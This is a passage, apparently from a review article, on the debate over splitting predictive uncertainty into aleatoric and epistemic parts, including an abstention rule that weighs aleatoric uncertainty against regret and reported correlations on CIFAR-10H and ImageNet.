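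Gillis and Trappenberg write in their 2026 review that splitting predictive entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts is a modelling convention and not a property of the data. The same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the input features. For example, more data won't remove the errors a linear model makes because it can't fit a curved boundary, but a more flexible model will.

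Defenders can accept much of this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give a best estimate of 20% based on little data. These are different states of knowledge, and only the second forecaster has much to gain from more records. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the chosen inputs and model, but it isn't arbitrary once those are fixed. Young's objection also leaves aleatoric uncertainty intact. He divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. Low density is mainly a sign of the second part. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that low density measures epistemic uncertainty as a whole.

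Paplhám and colleagues, who include Hüllermeier and Waegeman, also prove that the two parts have a practical use. Suppose a model may decline to answer, and its users want it to answer as often as possible while keeping both its average loss and its average regret below set limits. If $A$ is the true aleatoric uncertainty of an input and $E$ its regret, the best rule is to answer when

$$(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E \le \tau,$$

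where $\lambda$ lies between ½ and 1 and depends on the limits. At ½ the rule uses only the total, and at 1 it uses only regret.

They also add evidence to the earlier dispute over correlated estimates. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87, much higher than the 0.45 that Mucsányi and colleagues considered inevitable on ImageNet. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty more than it supports existing methods of estimating them. On the two datasets where total loss and regret clearly ranked images differently, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible rule than using its better estimate alone.
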